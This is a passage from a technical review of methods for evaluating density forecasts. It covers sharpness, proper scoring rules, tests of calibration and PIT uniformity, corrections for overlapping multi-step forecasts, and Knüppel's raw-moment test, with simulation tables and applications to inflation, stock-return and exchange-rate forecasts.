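All four forecasters' intervals contain about the right share of outcomes, but the ideal forecaster's are the narrowest. Gneiting and colleagues called the concentration of the forecast distributions sharpness. It depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. They proposed choosing the sharpest of the calibrated forecasts.

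A correct normal forecast with variance v has an average log score of −½ ln(2πv) − ½. The ideal forecast has variance 1 and the climatological forecast has variance 2, so the climatological forecast's average score is lower by ½ ln 2, or about 0.35 per outcome. After 100 outcomes, the ideal forecaster has typically given the observed data a joint density about 10¹⁵ times higher. A test of whether the average score difference is zero has about a 50% chance of detecting the difference with 16 outcomes. A KS test would reject the climatological forecaster no more often than the ideal one at any sample size.

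A second measure, the continuous ranked probability score, gave the same ranking. It integrates the squared difference between the forecast CDF and a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, over all thresholds. Corradi and Swanson had averaged the same squared difference over 100 inflation rates. Because the difference cannot exceed 1, a single extreme outcome worsens this score less than it worsens the log score.

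### Complete calibration

Mitchell and Wallis (2011) argued in *Evaluating Density Forecasts: Forecast Combinations, Model Mixtures, Calibration and Sharpness* that the example was unrealistic for time series, and concluded that forecasters didn't need sharpness as an extra criterion. Successive outcomes in the example are unrelated, so past outcomes don't help predict future ones. In most forecasting problems they do, and a forecaster who neglects them leaves dependence in the PIT values. Mitchell and Wallis used the term complete calibration for PIT values that are both uniform and independent.

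Their own example is a second-order autoregression, which Wallis (2011) also describes in *Combining Forecasts*. One forecaster uses only the latest value, and another gets the data a period late and uses only the value before it. Each issues the correct normal distribution given the one value she uses, so both have uniform PIT values.

The table gives the correlation of inverse-normal-transformed PIT values with those one and two periods earlier. It covers the series from the discussion of incomplete models, in which each value is 0.2 times the sum of the previous two plus a standard normal shock. It also covers the forecasters of Gneiting and colleagues, first in the original design and then in a version where each period's μ has a correlation of 0.8 with the previous one.

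| Forecaster | One period earlier | Two periods earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Climatological, unrelated means | 0 | 0 |
| Climatological, persistent means | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Unfocused or Hamill's, either kind of mean | 0 | 0 |
| Latest value only | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Value from two periods ago only | 0.19 | 0.00 |

When the means are persistent, which is more like real weather, about 25 outcomes are enough to detect the climatological forecaster. The forecaster with late data would fail a test of first-order correlation about half the time with 106 outcomes. The forecaster who uses only the latest value would need about 1,500 outcomes to fail the same test as often, because her correlation is at the second lag and Berkowitz's three-restriction test checks for correlation only at the first.

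Independence tests cannot detect the unfocused forecaster or Hamill's forecaster. Their PIT values depend only on the current shock and a random choice made anew each period, so the values are independent regardless of how the means change. Mitchell and Wallis's reply therefore answers the example of the climatological forecaster in realistic settings, but not examples of forecasters whose errors are random from one period to the next.

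Tsyplakov (2011) made a more general objection in *Evaluating Density Forecasts: A Comment*. Complete calibration is sufficient when forecasts use only the series' own past, because past PIT values then contain the same information as past outcomes. When the forecaster can also use another series, PIT values can be uniform and independent even if the forecasts use that extra information poorly. Each PIT value should therefore be uniform given everything the forecaster knew.

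Even dependence on the past can be too complicated to find. Tsyplakov constructed a series in which every value is N(0,1) and uncorrelated with earlier values, but the previous value determines the next almost exactly through a very jagged function. The usual tests would accept N(0,1) as a good forecast, yet if the remaining variance is 0.01, a forecaster who knows the function gains 2.3 in log score per outcome. Comparing scores reveals this difference only if somebody has found the function and issued the better forecast.

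### When the sharpest forecast is wrong

Choosing the sharpest calibrated forecast is safe only if calibration is defined strictly. Gneiting and colleagues showed that forecast distributions can have uniform PIT values and still be narrower on average than the true ones. Suppose that outcomes have a standard deviation of 1 on turbulent days and 0.25 on calm days, with equal numbers of each. A forecaster issues an equal mixture of normals with standard deviations 1 and 0.5 on turbulent days, and 0.5 and 0.25 on calm days. These forecasts are too narrow on turbulent days and too wide on calm ones, but the errors offset each other so that the PIT values are exactly uniform overall. The forecasts have an average variance of 0.39, compared with 0.53 for the true distributions. The true distributions still have a better log score, by about 0.09 per outcome.

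Tsyplakov's stricter definition, which he called auto-calibration, requires that across all the days on which a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow that distribution. The forecaster in the example fails because outcomes on turbulent days are more spread out than his forecasts for those days.

The conjecture that the sharpest forecast is the best can be proved for auto-calibrated forecasts. Suppose the score is proper, so no forecaster can raise her expected score by issuing a distribution other than the true one. If she is auto-calibrated, outcomes follow F whenever she issues F. Her expected score is then the average score of F under F itself, which depends only on the forecast and measures its sharpness. The ideal forecast has the highest expected score, so it is the sharpest auto-calibrated forecast.

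For miscalibrated forecasts, the expected score equals the sharpness of the recalibrated forecast minus a penalty for the distance between the issued and recalibrated versions. A user may reasonably prefer a slightly miscalibrated forecast based on better information. For example, the two forecasters in the autoregression could combine their densities by Wallis's logarithmic method, which here averages their means and keeps their variance. The combined forecast would be a little too wide, because the variance of its errors is 2.5 percent smaller than the forecast variance. It would still score 0.0125 higher per outcome than either of the two calibrated forecasts.

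### Ranking forecasts by likelihood

The log score is the natural choice for ranking because the average difference in score between two forecasts equals the difference in their Kullback-Leibler distances from the true density f. We don't need to know f to compare them, because the term ln f(y) appears in every forecast's distance and cancels. The score is also proper, meaning that no forecast density p scores higher on average than f when outcomes come from f. This holds because ln x is never larger than x − 1, so the average of ln(p/f) is at most the average of p/f − 1, which is zero.

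Diebold, Gunther and Tay had shown that no ranking of incorrect densities suits all users, so a ranking by log score is one choice among several. It does show how models compare, which a pass-or-fail test does not. *Comparing Density Forecast Models* (Bao, Lee and Saltoğlu, 2007) demonstrated this with 80 models of daily stock returns, which combined ten shapes for the shocks with eight volatility models. Bao and colleagues estimated them on rolling windows of 1,703 days and forecast the next 1,700 days, up to June 2003.

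They first tested each model with a generalised form of Berkowitz's likelihood ratio, which allows more lags and a non-normal shape. Dividing the statistic by twice the number of forecasts gives an estimate of the Kullback-Leibler distance that uses only the PIT values. The test rejected all 80 models at the 1 percent level for the S&P 500 and at the 5 percent level for the NASDAQ index. They then compared the models' average log scores. The table shows five of the models for the S&P 500. APARCH is a volatility model in which price falls and rises can affect later volatility differently. Component GARCH lets the effect of a shock fade slowly.

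| Volatility model and shocks | Distance estimated from PIT values | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| GARCH, normal | 0.0277 | −1.6437 |
| GARCH, t | 0.0104 | −1.6288 |
| APARCH, normal | 0.0193 | −1.6135 |
| Component GARCH, mixture of two normals | 0.0056 | −1.6274 |
| APARCH, mixture of two normals | 0.0086 | −1.6030 |

Bao and colleagues judged the two rankings broadly consistent, but the top model differs. Component GARCH with mixture shocks has the smallest distance by PIT values, and APARCH with mixture shocks has the best log score, by 0.024 a day. The distance estimated from PIT values reflects only a wrong shape and correlation in the level of the transformed values, because its fitted density can describe no other faults. A model can therefore do well on it while misjudging which days will be volatile. The log score penalises that misjudgement each day, and changing from GARCH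 to APARCH improved the normal model's log score about twice as much as t shocks did.

The best of 80 models may rank first by luck. Bao and colleagues therefore used Halbert White's "reality check", which resamples the score differences to test whether any model beats a benchmark, in this case GARCH with normal shocks. The p-value was 0.007 for the S&P 500, but 0.145 for the NASDAQ, or 0.097 in a version of the test that gives less influence to very poor models.

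Estimation error matters less here than in the KS test. Maximum likelihood estimation chooses the parameters that maximize the average log score, so the average score is flat near its maximum and small errors in the parameters barely change it. In large samples, these errors therefore drop out of the variance of the score difference. To compare just two forecasts, the tester divides the average score difference by its standard error and compares the result with the standard normal distribution, as Diebold and Roberto Mariano proposed for point forecasts in 1995.

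### Scores for the tails

A risk manager may care only about large losses. Amisano and Giacomini (2007), in *Comparing Density Forecasts via Weighted Likelihood Ratio Tests*, multiplied the difference in log scores by a weight that depends on the outcome:

w(y) × [ln p₁(y) − ln p₂(y)]

A weighted logarithmic score might give weight 1 to outcomes below a threshold r and 0 to all others. Diks, Panchenko and van Dijk (2008), in *Partial Likelihood-Based Scoring Rules for Evaluating Density Forecasts in Tails*, showed that this score favours forecasts with fat tails even when they are wrong. They compared a standard normal forecast with a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, scaled to the same variance. Below about −2.5 the t density is higher, so any outcome there favours the t forecast. An outcome of −3 gives it an advantage of 0.55. With the threshold at −2.5, outcomes above it have no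 weight, so the t forecast is never penalised for assigning too much probability to the tail. In 10,000 simulated samples of 2,000 normal outcomes, the weighted score almost always favoured the t forecast.

Unweighted log scores avoid this because a density must integrate to 1, so a forecaster who adds probability in one place has to remove it elsewhere. Diks and colleagues restored that discipline in two ways. The conditional likelihood score divides the density in the tail by the forecast probability of the tail, so it judges only the tail's shape. The censored likelihood score is

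ln p(y) if y ≤ r, and ln(1 − P(r)) if y > r

where P is the forecast CDF. This also rewards forecasting the right frequency of tail outcomes. In the example, the normal forecast gives the tail a probability of 0.6 percent and the t forecast gives it 1.2 percent. If the normal is right, about one outcome in 161 falls in the tail. The t forecast gains 0.36 on average there and loses almost 0.9 in total on the other 160. Both corrected scores favoured the normal forecast in the simulations, and the censored version separated the two more clearly.

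The weights can also fade gradually around the threshold or cover the middle of the distribution, which might suit a central bank that aims to keep inflation within a range. However, a narrower region contains fewer observations. With a threshold of −2.5, a year of daily returns contains one or two tail outcomes if the normal forecast is right.

### Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests of forecast errors

Hassani and Silva (2015), in *A Kolmogorov-Smirnov Based Test for Comparing the Predictive Accuracy of Two Sets of Forecasts*, also used the KS test to compare forecasts directly. They applied the two-sample version, which measures the largest gap between two empirical CDFs, to the absolute or squared errors of rival point forecasts. The two-sided version tests whether the errors have different distributions. The one-sided version tests whether one forecaster's errors are stochastically smaller, meaning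 that they are at least as likely as the rival's to fall below any given size.

Hassani and Silva reported that the test had the right size at various horizons and gave its largest gains in small samples. But it uses only the errors of the point forecasts, so it doesn't assess calibration, and two forecasters with the same means but very different spreads get the same result.

The usual critical value for two samples of n errors, 1.36 × √(2/n), assumes that the errors are independent both within each sample and between the two. Competing forecasts of the same outcomes usually miss in the same direction, so the samples are not independent of each other, and the test rejects too rarely when the forecasts are equally good. Errors of multi-step forecasts are also correlated over time, which raises the rejection rate.

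Ignoring the pairing also wastes information. For the ideal and climatological forecasters, the largest gap between the CDFs of their absolute errors is 0.166, and the critical value falls to that level at about 134 outcomes. Diebold and Mariano's test on the period-by-period differences in squared errors has an even chance of rejecting equal accuracy at about 23 outcomes.

### Calibration given the forecast

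In *Uniform calibration tests for forecasting systems with small lead time*, Bröcker (2022) also used the largest deviation, but to test whether outcomes agree with the forecast at every value the forecast takes, instead of on average over all of them. The test applies to a forecast mean, a forecast quantile or the forecast probability of an event, but not to a whole density.

For mean forecasts f₁, …, f_n, the statistic is the largest absolute value, over all thresholds ζ, of

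V(ζ) = (1/√(n·γ)) × the sum of (y_t − f_t) over the periods in which f_t ≤ ζ

where γ is the average squared error. The tester in effect sorts the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up the errors in that order. If the forecasts are calibrated, the errors have mean zero at each step, and the running total behaves like the Brownian motion in Bai's test. The 5 percent critical value is again 2.24. A KS staircase has to return to the 45-degree line at the end, but this total is free to finish anywhere, so the critical value is higher than 1.36. For a quantile forecast at level α, the tester replaces each error with 1 − α if the outcome is at or below the forecast and −α if it is above, and uses α(1 − α) for γ. Nothing then has to be estimated.

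Such a test can detect forecasters that independence tests miss. When the unfocused forecaster issues an equal mixture of normals centred on 1 and 2, the true mean is more likely to be 1 than 2, since means near zero are more common, so the outcomes average 1.18 rather than the 1.5 he forecast. Below zero the error has the opposite sign, so the running total of the errors climbs until the forecasts reach zero and then falls. At about 690 outcomes, the average peak reaches the critical value, which gives the test at least even odds of detecting him. Hamill's forecaster requires about 1,440 outcomes. The test does not detect the climatological forecaster, because she issues only one distribution and it is right on average. Bröcker's theory also excludes her, because it requires forecasts that vary continuously.

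In Bröcker's simulations of correct forecasts, with samples of 91 to 728, his test rejected between 3.2 and 5.1 percent of the time at the 5 percent level. A regression of the errors on the forecasts had more power than his test against event probabilities with a distortion that a straight line could largely correct. When he distorted mean forecasts and then removed the linear part of the error, the regression had almost no power, while his test detected the remaining error more often as the sample grew.

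He also tried it on 1,000 day-ahead temperature forecasts for two German cities from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which runs 50 simulations of the atmosphere to produce each forecast. In Nuremberg, the overall share of outcomes below the median forecast was acceptable, with a p-value of about 0.2, but the new test gave a p-value of 0.001. Temperatures fell below the median too often when the forecast was colder than normal for the season and too rarely when it was warmer, and the two errors cancelled in the overall share.

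Bröcker's proof requires that the forecaster know each outcome before issuing the next forecast. For forecasts issued L periods ahead, he suggested splitting the record into L series, each containing every L-th forecast, and testing each series separately. The tester then has to tighten the critical value to allow for L tests, so the procedure rejects correct forecasts less often than intended.

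## Forecasts several steps ahead and moment-based tests (2005-2015)

Knüppel (2015), in *Evaluating the Calibration of Multi-Step-Ahead Density Forecasts Using Raw Moments*, set out to test density forecasts made several steps ahead. Suppose a forecaster issues a density forecast of inflation every month for the month six months ahead, so that in January she forecasts July and in February she forecasts August. If July inflation turns out far above the January forecast, August inflation will probably be above the February forecast too. Even an ideal forecaster can't prevent this, because she issues the February forecast five months before she sees the July figure.

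If inflation changes each month by an independent normal shock that never fades, the error of the January forecast is the sum of the six shocks from February to July, and the error of the February forecast is the sum of the six from March to August. The two errors share five of their six shocks, so their correlation is 5/6. Errors six or more months apart share no shocks. The PIT values have almost the same correlations as the errors.

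| Months between forecasts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of forecast errors | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Correlation of PIT values | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 |

Statisticians call this pattern, in which correlations can be nonzero up to the fifth lag and are zero after it, a moving average of order five. In general, ideal forecasts h periods ahead give errors that follow a moving average of order h − 1. Independence of all PIT values is therefore the wrong standard at longer horizons. In *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026) instead define forecasts as calibrated if each PIT value is uniform given all the PIT values from at least h periods earlier.

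Each PIT value in the example is still exactly uniform, but the empirical CDF tends to lie further from the 45-degree line. At the median, the scaled gap has a standard deviation of 1.06, compared with 0.50 for independent forecasts, so it falls outside the 5 percent KS band 20 percent of the time instead of 0.7 percent. The ordinary KS test rejects this ideal forecaster even more often, because the empirical CDF can also leave the band elsewhere.

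Climate researchers face the same problem with daily temperatures. In *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation*, Lanzante (2021) applied the two-sample KS test to simulated series in which each value depends on the one before. At high correlations, the ordinary test gave a significant result in roughly 30 to 50 percent of the comparisons where a test with simulated critical values did not.

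Climate researchers often replace the number of observations n with an effective number, n(1 − r)/(1 + r), where r is the correlation between neighbours. Lanzante found that this overcorrects. No single effective number can correct the KS test exactly, because dependence inflates the variance of the empirical distribution function by different amounts at different points. In the six-month example, dependence multiplies the variance by about 4.5 at the median and 3.4 at the fifth percentile.

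Splitting the record into h series, as Bröcker suggested, makes the observations within each series independent but leaves few per series. At a six-month horizon, ten years of monthly forecasts give six series of 20, and the critical gap for 20 observations is 0.29 even before adjusting for running six tests. Grob and colleagues had at most 175 monthly forecasts of euro-area inflation, so splitting them at the 12-month horizon left about 14 per series.

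They also ran the ordinary KS test on the unsplit forecasts. It rejected a no-change forecast at six months (p = 0.04) and a rolling-mean forecast at twelve (p = 0.01), while their test, which allows for the overlap, did not reject either. They called the KS results difficult to interpret. The overlap may have produced false rejections, or splitting the forecasts may have left their test with too little power to detect real faults.

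Corradi and Swanson's block bootstrap keeps the whole sample but needs new critical values each time. Knüppel wanted a test with a standard table of critical values. Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025) recently developed the block bootstrap further in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*.

### Measuring the variance of an average

Tests based on averages can have one. The average of a long series is approximately normal even when neighbouring values depend on each other, so the tester needs only its variance. For a series x_t with mean zero, let γ₀ be the variance and γ_j the covariance between values j periods apart. The sum of T values has a variance made up of T copies of γ₀ and, for each lag j, 2(T − j) copies of γ_j. Dividing by T and letting T grow gives the long-run variance:

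Ω = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + γ₃ + …)

The variance of the average is about Ω/T. Ω is γ₀ for independent values, and 1 + 2 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1)/6 = 6 for the inverse normal transforms in the six-month example. The average over 120 monthly forecasts is therefore no more precise than the average over 20 independent ones.

In practice the tester has to estimate the covariances from the sample, and she can't simply add up all the sample covariances. Their sum exactly equals T times the squared average, so dividing T times the squared average by it would give 1 for every data set.

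She therefore has to stop at some lag m, but a plain sum up to that lag can be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Lecture slides from Northwestern University (2021) give the simplest case, the one-lag estimate γ₀ + 2γ₁, which is negative whenever the sample covariance γ₁ is below −½γ₀.

Whitney Newey and Kenneth West solved this in 1987 by giving distant lags less weight. Lag j gets the weight 1 − j/(m + 1), so with one lag the estimate is γ₀ + γ₁, which can't be negative. However, the estimate is too low when the true covariances are positive. In the six-month example, where the correct value is 6, the weights would give 4.1 with m = 5 and 5.0 with m = 11, even if the tester knew every covariance exactly. A low estimate makes the test reject too often, while a larger m adds more noise from poorly measured covariances. The bias disappears in large samples if m grows slowly with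 the sample size.

### Two tests borrowed for the purpose

Bai and Ng (2005), in *Tests for Skewness, Kurtosis, and Normality for Time Series Data*, adapted the Jarque-Bera test to dependent data by replacing ordinary variances with long-run ones. Forecasters could apply the adapted test to the inverse normal transforms w_t, which should be normal at any horizon. The test uses the averages of (w_t − w̄)³ and (w_t − w̄)⁴ − 3s⁴, where w̄ is the sample mean and s² the sample variance. Estimating w̄ and s² adds noise, so testing these two moments requires the long-run variances and covariances of four series. Under normality, both averages should be close to zero, and the statistic is chi-squared with two degrees of freedom in large samples.

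Bai and Ng tested whether a series was normal with any mean and variance. For a density forecast to be correct, w_t must also have mean 0 and variance 1. If a normal forecast has the right mean but twice the right standard deviation, w_t is normal with a standard deviation of one half. Its skewness is still 0 and its kurtosis 3, so the test cannot detect the error at any sample size.

Other forecasters adapted Berkowitz's likelihood-ratio test by keeping his first-order autoregression for w_t but dropping the restriction ρ = 0. The null hypothesis is then μ = 0 and σ² = 1 − ρ², so w_t has variance 1 for any ρ. The statistic has two degrees of freedom. Clements used this version in 2004 to assess the Bank of England's inflation forecasts, and Mitchell and Hall also used it.

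The test uses the autoregression to estimate the variance of the average. An autoregression with coefficient ρ has correlations ρ, ρ², ρ³ and so on, so its long-run variance is (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). The six-month forecasts have a first correlation of 5/6, which gives a long-run variance of 11, but the true value is 6. The test therefore overstates the variance of the average and rejects correct forecasts too rarely, even in large samples.

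The error can also go in the other direction. One of the earlier examples was a forecaster who used only the latest value of a series that depends on its last two. Her w_t have a first correlation of −0.05, which implies a long-run variance of about 0.9, but the correlation of 0.19 at the second lag helps to raise the true variance to 1.5. The test therefore rejects her forecasts too often.

According to Knüppel's (2012) slides on his test, some forecasters kept using tests for independent data and issued a warning.

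### Knüppel's raw-moment test

Bai and Ng's test does not use the fact that the null hypothesis fixes every moment of the PIT values. Knüppel started from this fact, which means the tester does not have to estimate a mean or variance and can use raw moments, which are averages of powers. A wrong variance then changes the fourth moment as well as the second. If w_t is normal with mean 0 and variance σ², its kurtosis is 3 for every σ, but the average of w_t⁴ tends to 3σ⁴.

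He first rescaled each PIT value z_t to have mean 0 and variance 1:

s_t = √12 × (z_t − ½)

If the forecast is correct, s_t is uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, so the averages of its first four powers should be close to 0, 1, 0 and 1.8. The first and third expected values are zero by symmetry, and the fourth is 144 × 1/80, where 1/80 is the expected value of (z_t − ½)⁴.

For each period, the tester then records the four deviations s_t, s_t² − 1, s_t³ and s_t⁴ − 1.8. Let D be the vector of their averages over T forecasts. In large samples √T × D is normal with mean zero, and its covariance matrix Ω holds the long-run variances of the four series and the long-run covariances between them. Multiplying by the inverse of Ω rescales the deviations and allows for the correlation between them:

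α = T × D′ Ω⁻¹ D

This is equivalent to summing the squares of four independent standard normal variables, so α is chi-squared with four degrees of freedom. The 5 percent critical value is 9.49 at every horizon because Ω accounts for the overlap. A test that uses only N of the moments has N degrees of freedom.

Knüppel also proved that the long-run covariance between an odd and an even power is zero when the transformed values are symmetric around zero. Setting those entries of Ω to zero, instead of estimating them, improved both size and power in his simulations. The statistic then splits into an odd part and an even part. For the first two moments it is

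α = T × (average of s_t)² / Ω₁ + T × (average of s_t² − 1)² / Ω₂

where Ω₁ and Ω₂ are the long-run variances of s_t and s_t².

For the ten forecasts from the first section, treated as independent, Ω₁ is 1 and Ω₂ is 1.8 − 1, or 0.8. s_t averages 0.348 and s_t² averages 0.814. The two terms are 1.21 and 0.43, which add up to 1.6 and give a p-value of 0.44. Repeating each error ten times raises the total to 16 and lowers the p-value to about 0.0003. If those hundred forecasts were six-month forecasts with the overlap described above, Ω₁ would be 5.9 instead of 1, and the first term would fall from 12.1 to 2.1, below the critical value of 3.84 for one moment.

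The two terms equal the first two squares in Neyman's smooth test on the same forecasts. Neyman's four curves are combinations of the same four powers, so the two tests are identical for independent forecasts when both use the theoretical covariances. Knüppel added the long-run covariance matrix, which makes the test valid when forecasts overlap.

### Sizes and power in simulations

In a 2011 working paper, Knüppel simulated samples of 50 to 1,000 forecasts. The outcomes always had a standard normal distribution over all periods. They followed either a first-order moving average, which corresponds to ideal forecasts two periods ahead, or a first-order autoregression, which resembles a long horizon. The correlation between neighbouring outcomes reached 0.50 for the moving average and 0.90 for the autoregression. Knüppel estimated the long-run variances with a smoother set of weights than Newey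 and West's, and reported that Newey and West's weights made the size errors only slightly larger.

The first table shows how often each test rejected correct forecasts at a nominal 5 percent level, in 200,000 simulations per case. The Berkowitz column is for the version of the test with two restrictions.

| Dependence | Forecasts | Berkowitz | Bai and Ng | Four raw moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
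| None | 200 | 5.0% | 9.0% | 4.6% |
| Two periods ahead | 50 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| Two periods ahead | 200 | 2.3% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Two periods ahead | 1,000 | 2.3% | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Long horizon | 50 | 9.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Long horizon | 200 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 7.3% |
| Long horizon | 1,000 | 5.2% | 4.1% | 6.5% |

The Berkowitz test stays at 2.3 percent for forecasts two periods ahead because it assumes the wrong form of dependence. It approaches 5 percent in the long-horizon rows because the data there follow the autoregression it assumes. The raw-moment test moves towards 5 percent in both cases, but slowly at the long horizon.

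These results use s_t. Knüppel also tried the raw moments of w_t, which gave much worse results. With 200 forecasts, the four-moment test rejected correct forecasts between 13 and 35 percent of the time. The difference comes from the fourth power. An outcome three standard deviations out adds 81 to the sum of w_t⁴, but no outcome can add more than 9 to the sum of s_t⁴, so the average of s_t⁴ becomes approximately normal in much smaller samples.

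To compare power, Knüppel used simulated critical values that give each test a size of exactly 5 percent. The next table shows rejection rates with 200 forecasts for the strongest dependence of each kind. The two-piece normal joins two half-normals with different spreads, so it is skewed. The mixture combines three normals and has the same first four moments as the standard normal but a visibly different shape.

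| Error in the forecast | Berkowitz, two periods ahead | Bai and Ng, two periods ahead | Four moments, two periods ahead | Berkowitz, long horizon | Bai and Ng, long horizon | Four moments, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean too low by half a standard deviation | 99% | 6% | 96% | 28% | 5% | 3% |
| Standard deviation two thirds of the true one | 100% | 5% | 99% | 83% | 6% | 4% |
| Standard deviation 1.5 times the true one | 100% | 4% | 100% | 33% | 4% | 7% |
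| Two-piece normal | 52% | 87% | 77% | 22% | 37% | 7% |
| t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom | 8% | 75% | 32% | 4% | 13% | 5% |
| Mixture of three normals | 15% | 14% | 98% | 10% | 27% | 32% |

For forecasts two periods ahead, the four-moment test has at least moderate power against every error, while each of its rivals has almost no power against at least one. Bai and Ng's test rejects forecasts with a wrong mean or variance about as often as correct ones.

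Its 75 percent rejection rate against the t distribution is of limited use for judging bank models. Knüppel used normal outcomes and a fat-tailed forecast, which gives w_t thin tails. Bank models usually have the opposite fault, with normal forecasts and fat-tailed returns. Bai and Ng found size errors that made kurtosis tests almost meaningless except for thin-tailed distributions.

The mixture result surprised Knüppel, because the fourth moment alone had no power against this error. With this error, s_t² averages about 1.10 instead of 1, but s_t⁴ averages almost exactly 1.8, the same as for uniform values. For uniform values, s_t² and s_t⁴ have a correlation of 0.96, so a sample with a high second moment but not a high fourth moment is very unlikely. For independent forecasts, using both moments gives about twelve times as much evidence per forecast as using the second moment alone.

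At the long horizon, the four-moment test has little power against most errors with 200 forecasts. The long-run variance of w_t there is 19, so 200 forecasts measure the mean about as precisely as ten independent ones would, which is too few for any test to have much power. With 1,000 forecasts, the four-moment test's power is 71 percent against the wrong mean and 99 percent against either wrong standard deviation. Knüppel recommended the four-moment test except in small samples with strong dependence, where he recommended Berkowitz's test even though it rejects too often. He also suggested using fewer moments in small samples. Against the wrong mean at the long horizon, the first moment alone has 17 percent power with 200 forecasts, compared with 3 percent for all four.

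### The Swiss franc against the dollar

Knüppel applied the tests to monthly forecasts of the exchange rate between the Swiss franc and the US dollar, with data from January 1971 to June 2011. Each forecast was a normal distribution. Its mean was the current rate, a forecast that economists had long found hard to beat, and its variance was estimated from the forecast errors of the previous eight years. This gave 385 forecasts at each horizon h from two to five months, and the correlations of their w_t closely matched those of a moving average of order h − 1.

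| Horizon | Average of s_t² | Average of s_t⁴ | p-value, Berkowitz | p-value, first two moments | p-value, four moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0.88 | 1.42 | 0.085 | 0.073 | 0.027 |
| 3 months | 0.88 | 1.42 | 0.191 | 0.175 | 0.039 |
| 4 months | 0.89 | 1.45 | 0.286 | 0.233 | 0.197 |
| 5 months | 0.91 | 1.47 | 0.380 | 0.351 | 0.166 |

The second moment is below 1 and the fourth is below 1.8 at every horizon, so the forecasts were too wide. The first and third moments are negative, and the histograms for two and three months have too few outcomes in the top tenth. Only the four-moment test rejects at the 5 percent level, and only at two and three months. Knüppel attributed the difference from the other tests to the higher moments, and thought that stronger dependence might have reduced the test's power at four and five months.

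The evidence is moderate. None of the four horizons has a p-value below 0.0125, the threshold after dividing 5 percent by four to allow for multiple tests. This adjustment is strict, however, because results at neighbouring horizons are closely related.

The test checks only uniformity, so a forecaster who ignores useful information can pass it. Knüppel outlined an extension to complete calibration, in which the tester regresses each of the four deviations on a constant and on its own value h periods earlier, then tests whether all the coefficients are zero. In *Temporal dependence in multi-step density forecasting models*, Dowd proposed another method for the same purpose. A tester who knows how the outcomes depend on each other can work out how the transformed values should depend on each other and test that pattern too. Dowd illustrated the method with the Bank of England's inflation fan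 charts.

### Errors that moments miss

A moment test can detect only errors that change the chosen moments. For example, the PIT values could have density 1 + P₅(2z − 1), where P₅ is the degree-five polynomial that follows Neyman's four and stays between −1 and 1. This density is 0 at z = 0 and 2 at z = 1, and the range between them divides into six bands that alternately contain too few and too many outcomes. The first four moments of s_t are still exactly 0, 1, 0 and 1.8, so the four-moment test will reject these forecasts about as often as correct ones, however many outcomes it has.

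The KS test eventually detects them, but the surpluses and shortages largely cancel in the cumulative distribution, where the largest gap is only 0.031, at the median. With independent forecasts, Massey's bound guarantees a 50% chance of rejection only after about 1,900 of them. A chi-square test on 20 histogram bins compares each bar with its expected height, so the errors don't cancel, and about 150 forecasts give it a 50% chance of rejection. The same cancellation weakens the KS test against any fault that spreads small errors of alternating sign over the distribution. Adding the fifth moment to a moment-based test would detect this example but not the sixth curve.

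In a discussion of the paper, Demetrescu (2012) pointed out that moment tests are not consistent unless they use many moments, so some wrong forecasts will pass at any sample size. He also tried a case where the forecast was always standard normal but the true variance was 0.4 in the first half of the sample and 1.6 in the second, averaging 1. With 500 independent outcomes, a test on the mean and variance of w_t rejected 5 percent of the time. A test on the first two moments of s_t rejected 49 percent of the time, and a test on all four rejected 76 percent. Demetrescu suggested that a test designed to find changes over time might do better still.

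Demetrescu's last experiment concerned estimated parameters, which Knüppel had left aside. He fitted a first-order autoregression to simulated data and tested the standardised residuals from the same sample. The four-moment test rejected the correct model about 1 percent of the time instead of the intended 5, and the tests on the first one or two moments never rejected it, even with 1,000 observations. These rates were low because fitting had already forced the residuals to have the right mean and variance. For forecasts of later data, Knüppel pointed to formulas published by Yi-Ting Chen in 2011 that a tester could use to correct the covariance matrix.

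Because each test is sensitive to different faults, forecasters often report several. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) applies four tests of uniformity: KS, Anderson-Darling, chi-square, and a test of the skewness and kurtosis of the inverse normal transforms. It also applies Berkowitz's test with all three restrictions and a test for correlation between PIT values.

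## Testing forecasts as they were issued, estimation error included (2013-2026)

Corradi and Swanson's bootstrap and Chen's formulas allow for estimation error, but only if the tester knows the model behind the forecasts, which outsiders often do not. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters, for example, asks a panel of economists each quarter for the probabilities that inflation and output growth will fall in various ranges. The panellists report that they use mathematical models, often several at once, and adjust the results by judgement, but they do not disclose the models. In a paper published in the *Journal of Econometrics* in 2019 after several years of drafts, Rossi and Sekhposyan argued that the only feasible approach in such cases is to test the forecasts as issued, with the estimation error included.

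### The null hypothesis

In their setup, a forecaster estimates a model on the latest R observations and issues a density forecast. The null hypothesis is that in every period this density, with its estimated parameters, equals the true distribution of the outcome given all information available at the time. The test therefore evaluates the model, the estimation method and the window length together, so the same model can pass with a window of 200 observations and fail with a window of 20.

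Corradi and Swanson instead test whether the model would be right at the parameter values to which its estimates converge. Suppose outcomes are independent normal draws, and a forecaster always issues a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the last ten outcomes. Corradi and Swanson's null hypothesis is true, because estimates from longer samples would converge to the true values, but Rossi and Sekhposyan's is false, because every density she issued had a slightly wrong mean and variance. Rejecting her forecasts is therefore a false alarm for the first test and a correct result for the second, so comparing their rejection rates would not show which test is better.

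Under the new null, the PIT values of one-period-ahead forecasts are independent and uniform, so Kolmogorov's limit applies without any correction, and Berkowitz's likelihood-ratio test needs none either. The proof requires the window R to stay fixed while the number of forecasts P grows. It also requires outcomes far apart in time to be nearly independent, which rules out series that wander without limit, such as share prices.

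### The band and its critical values

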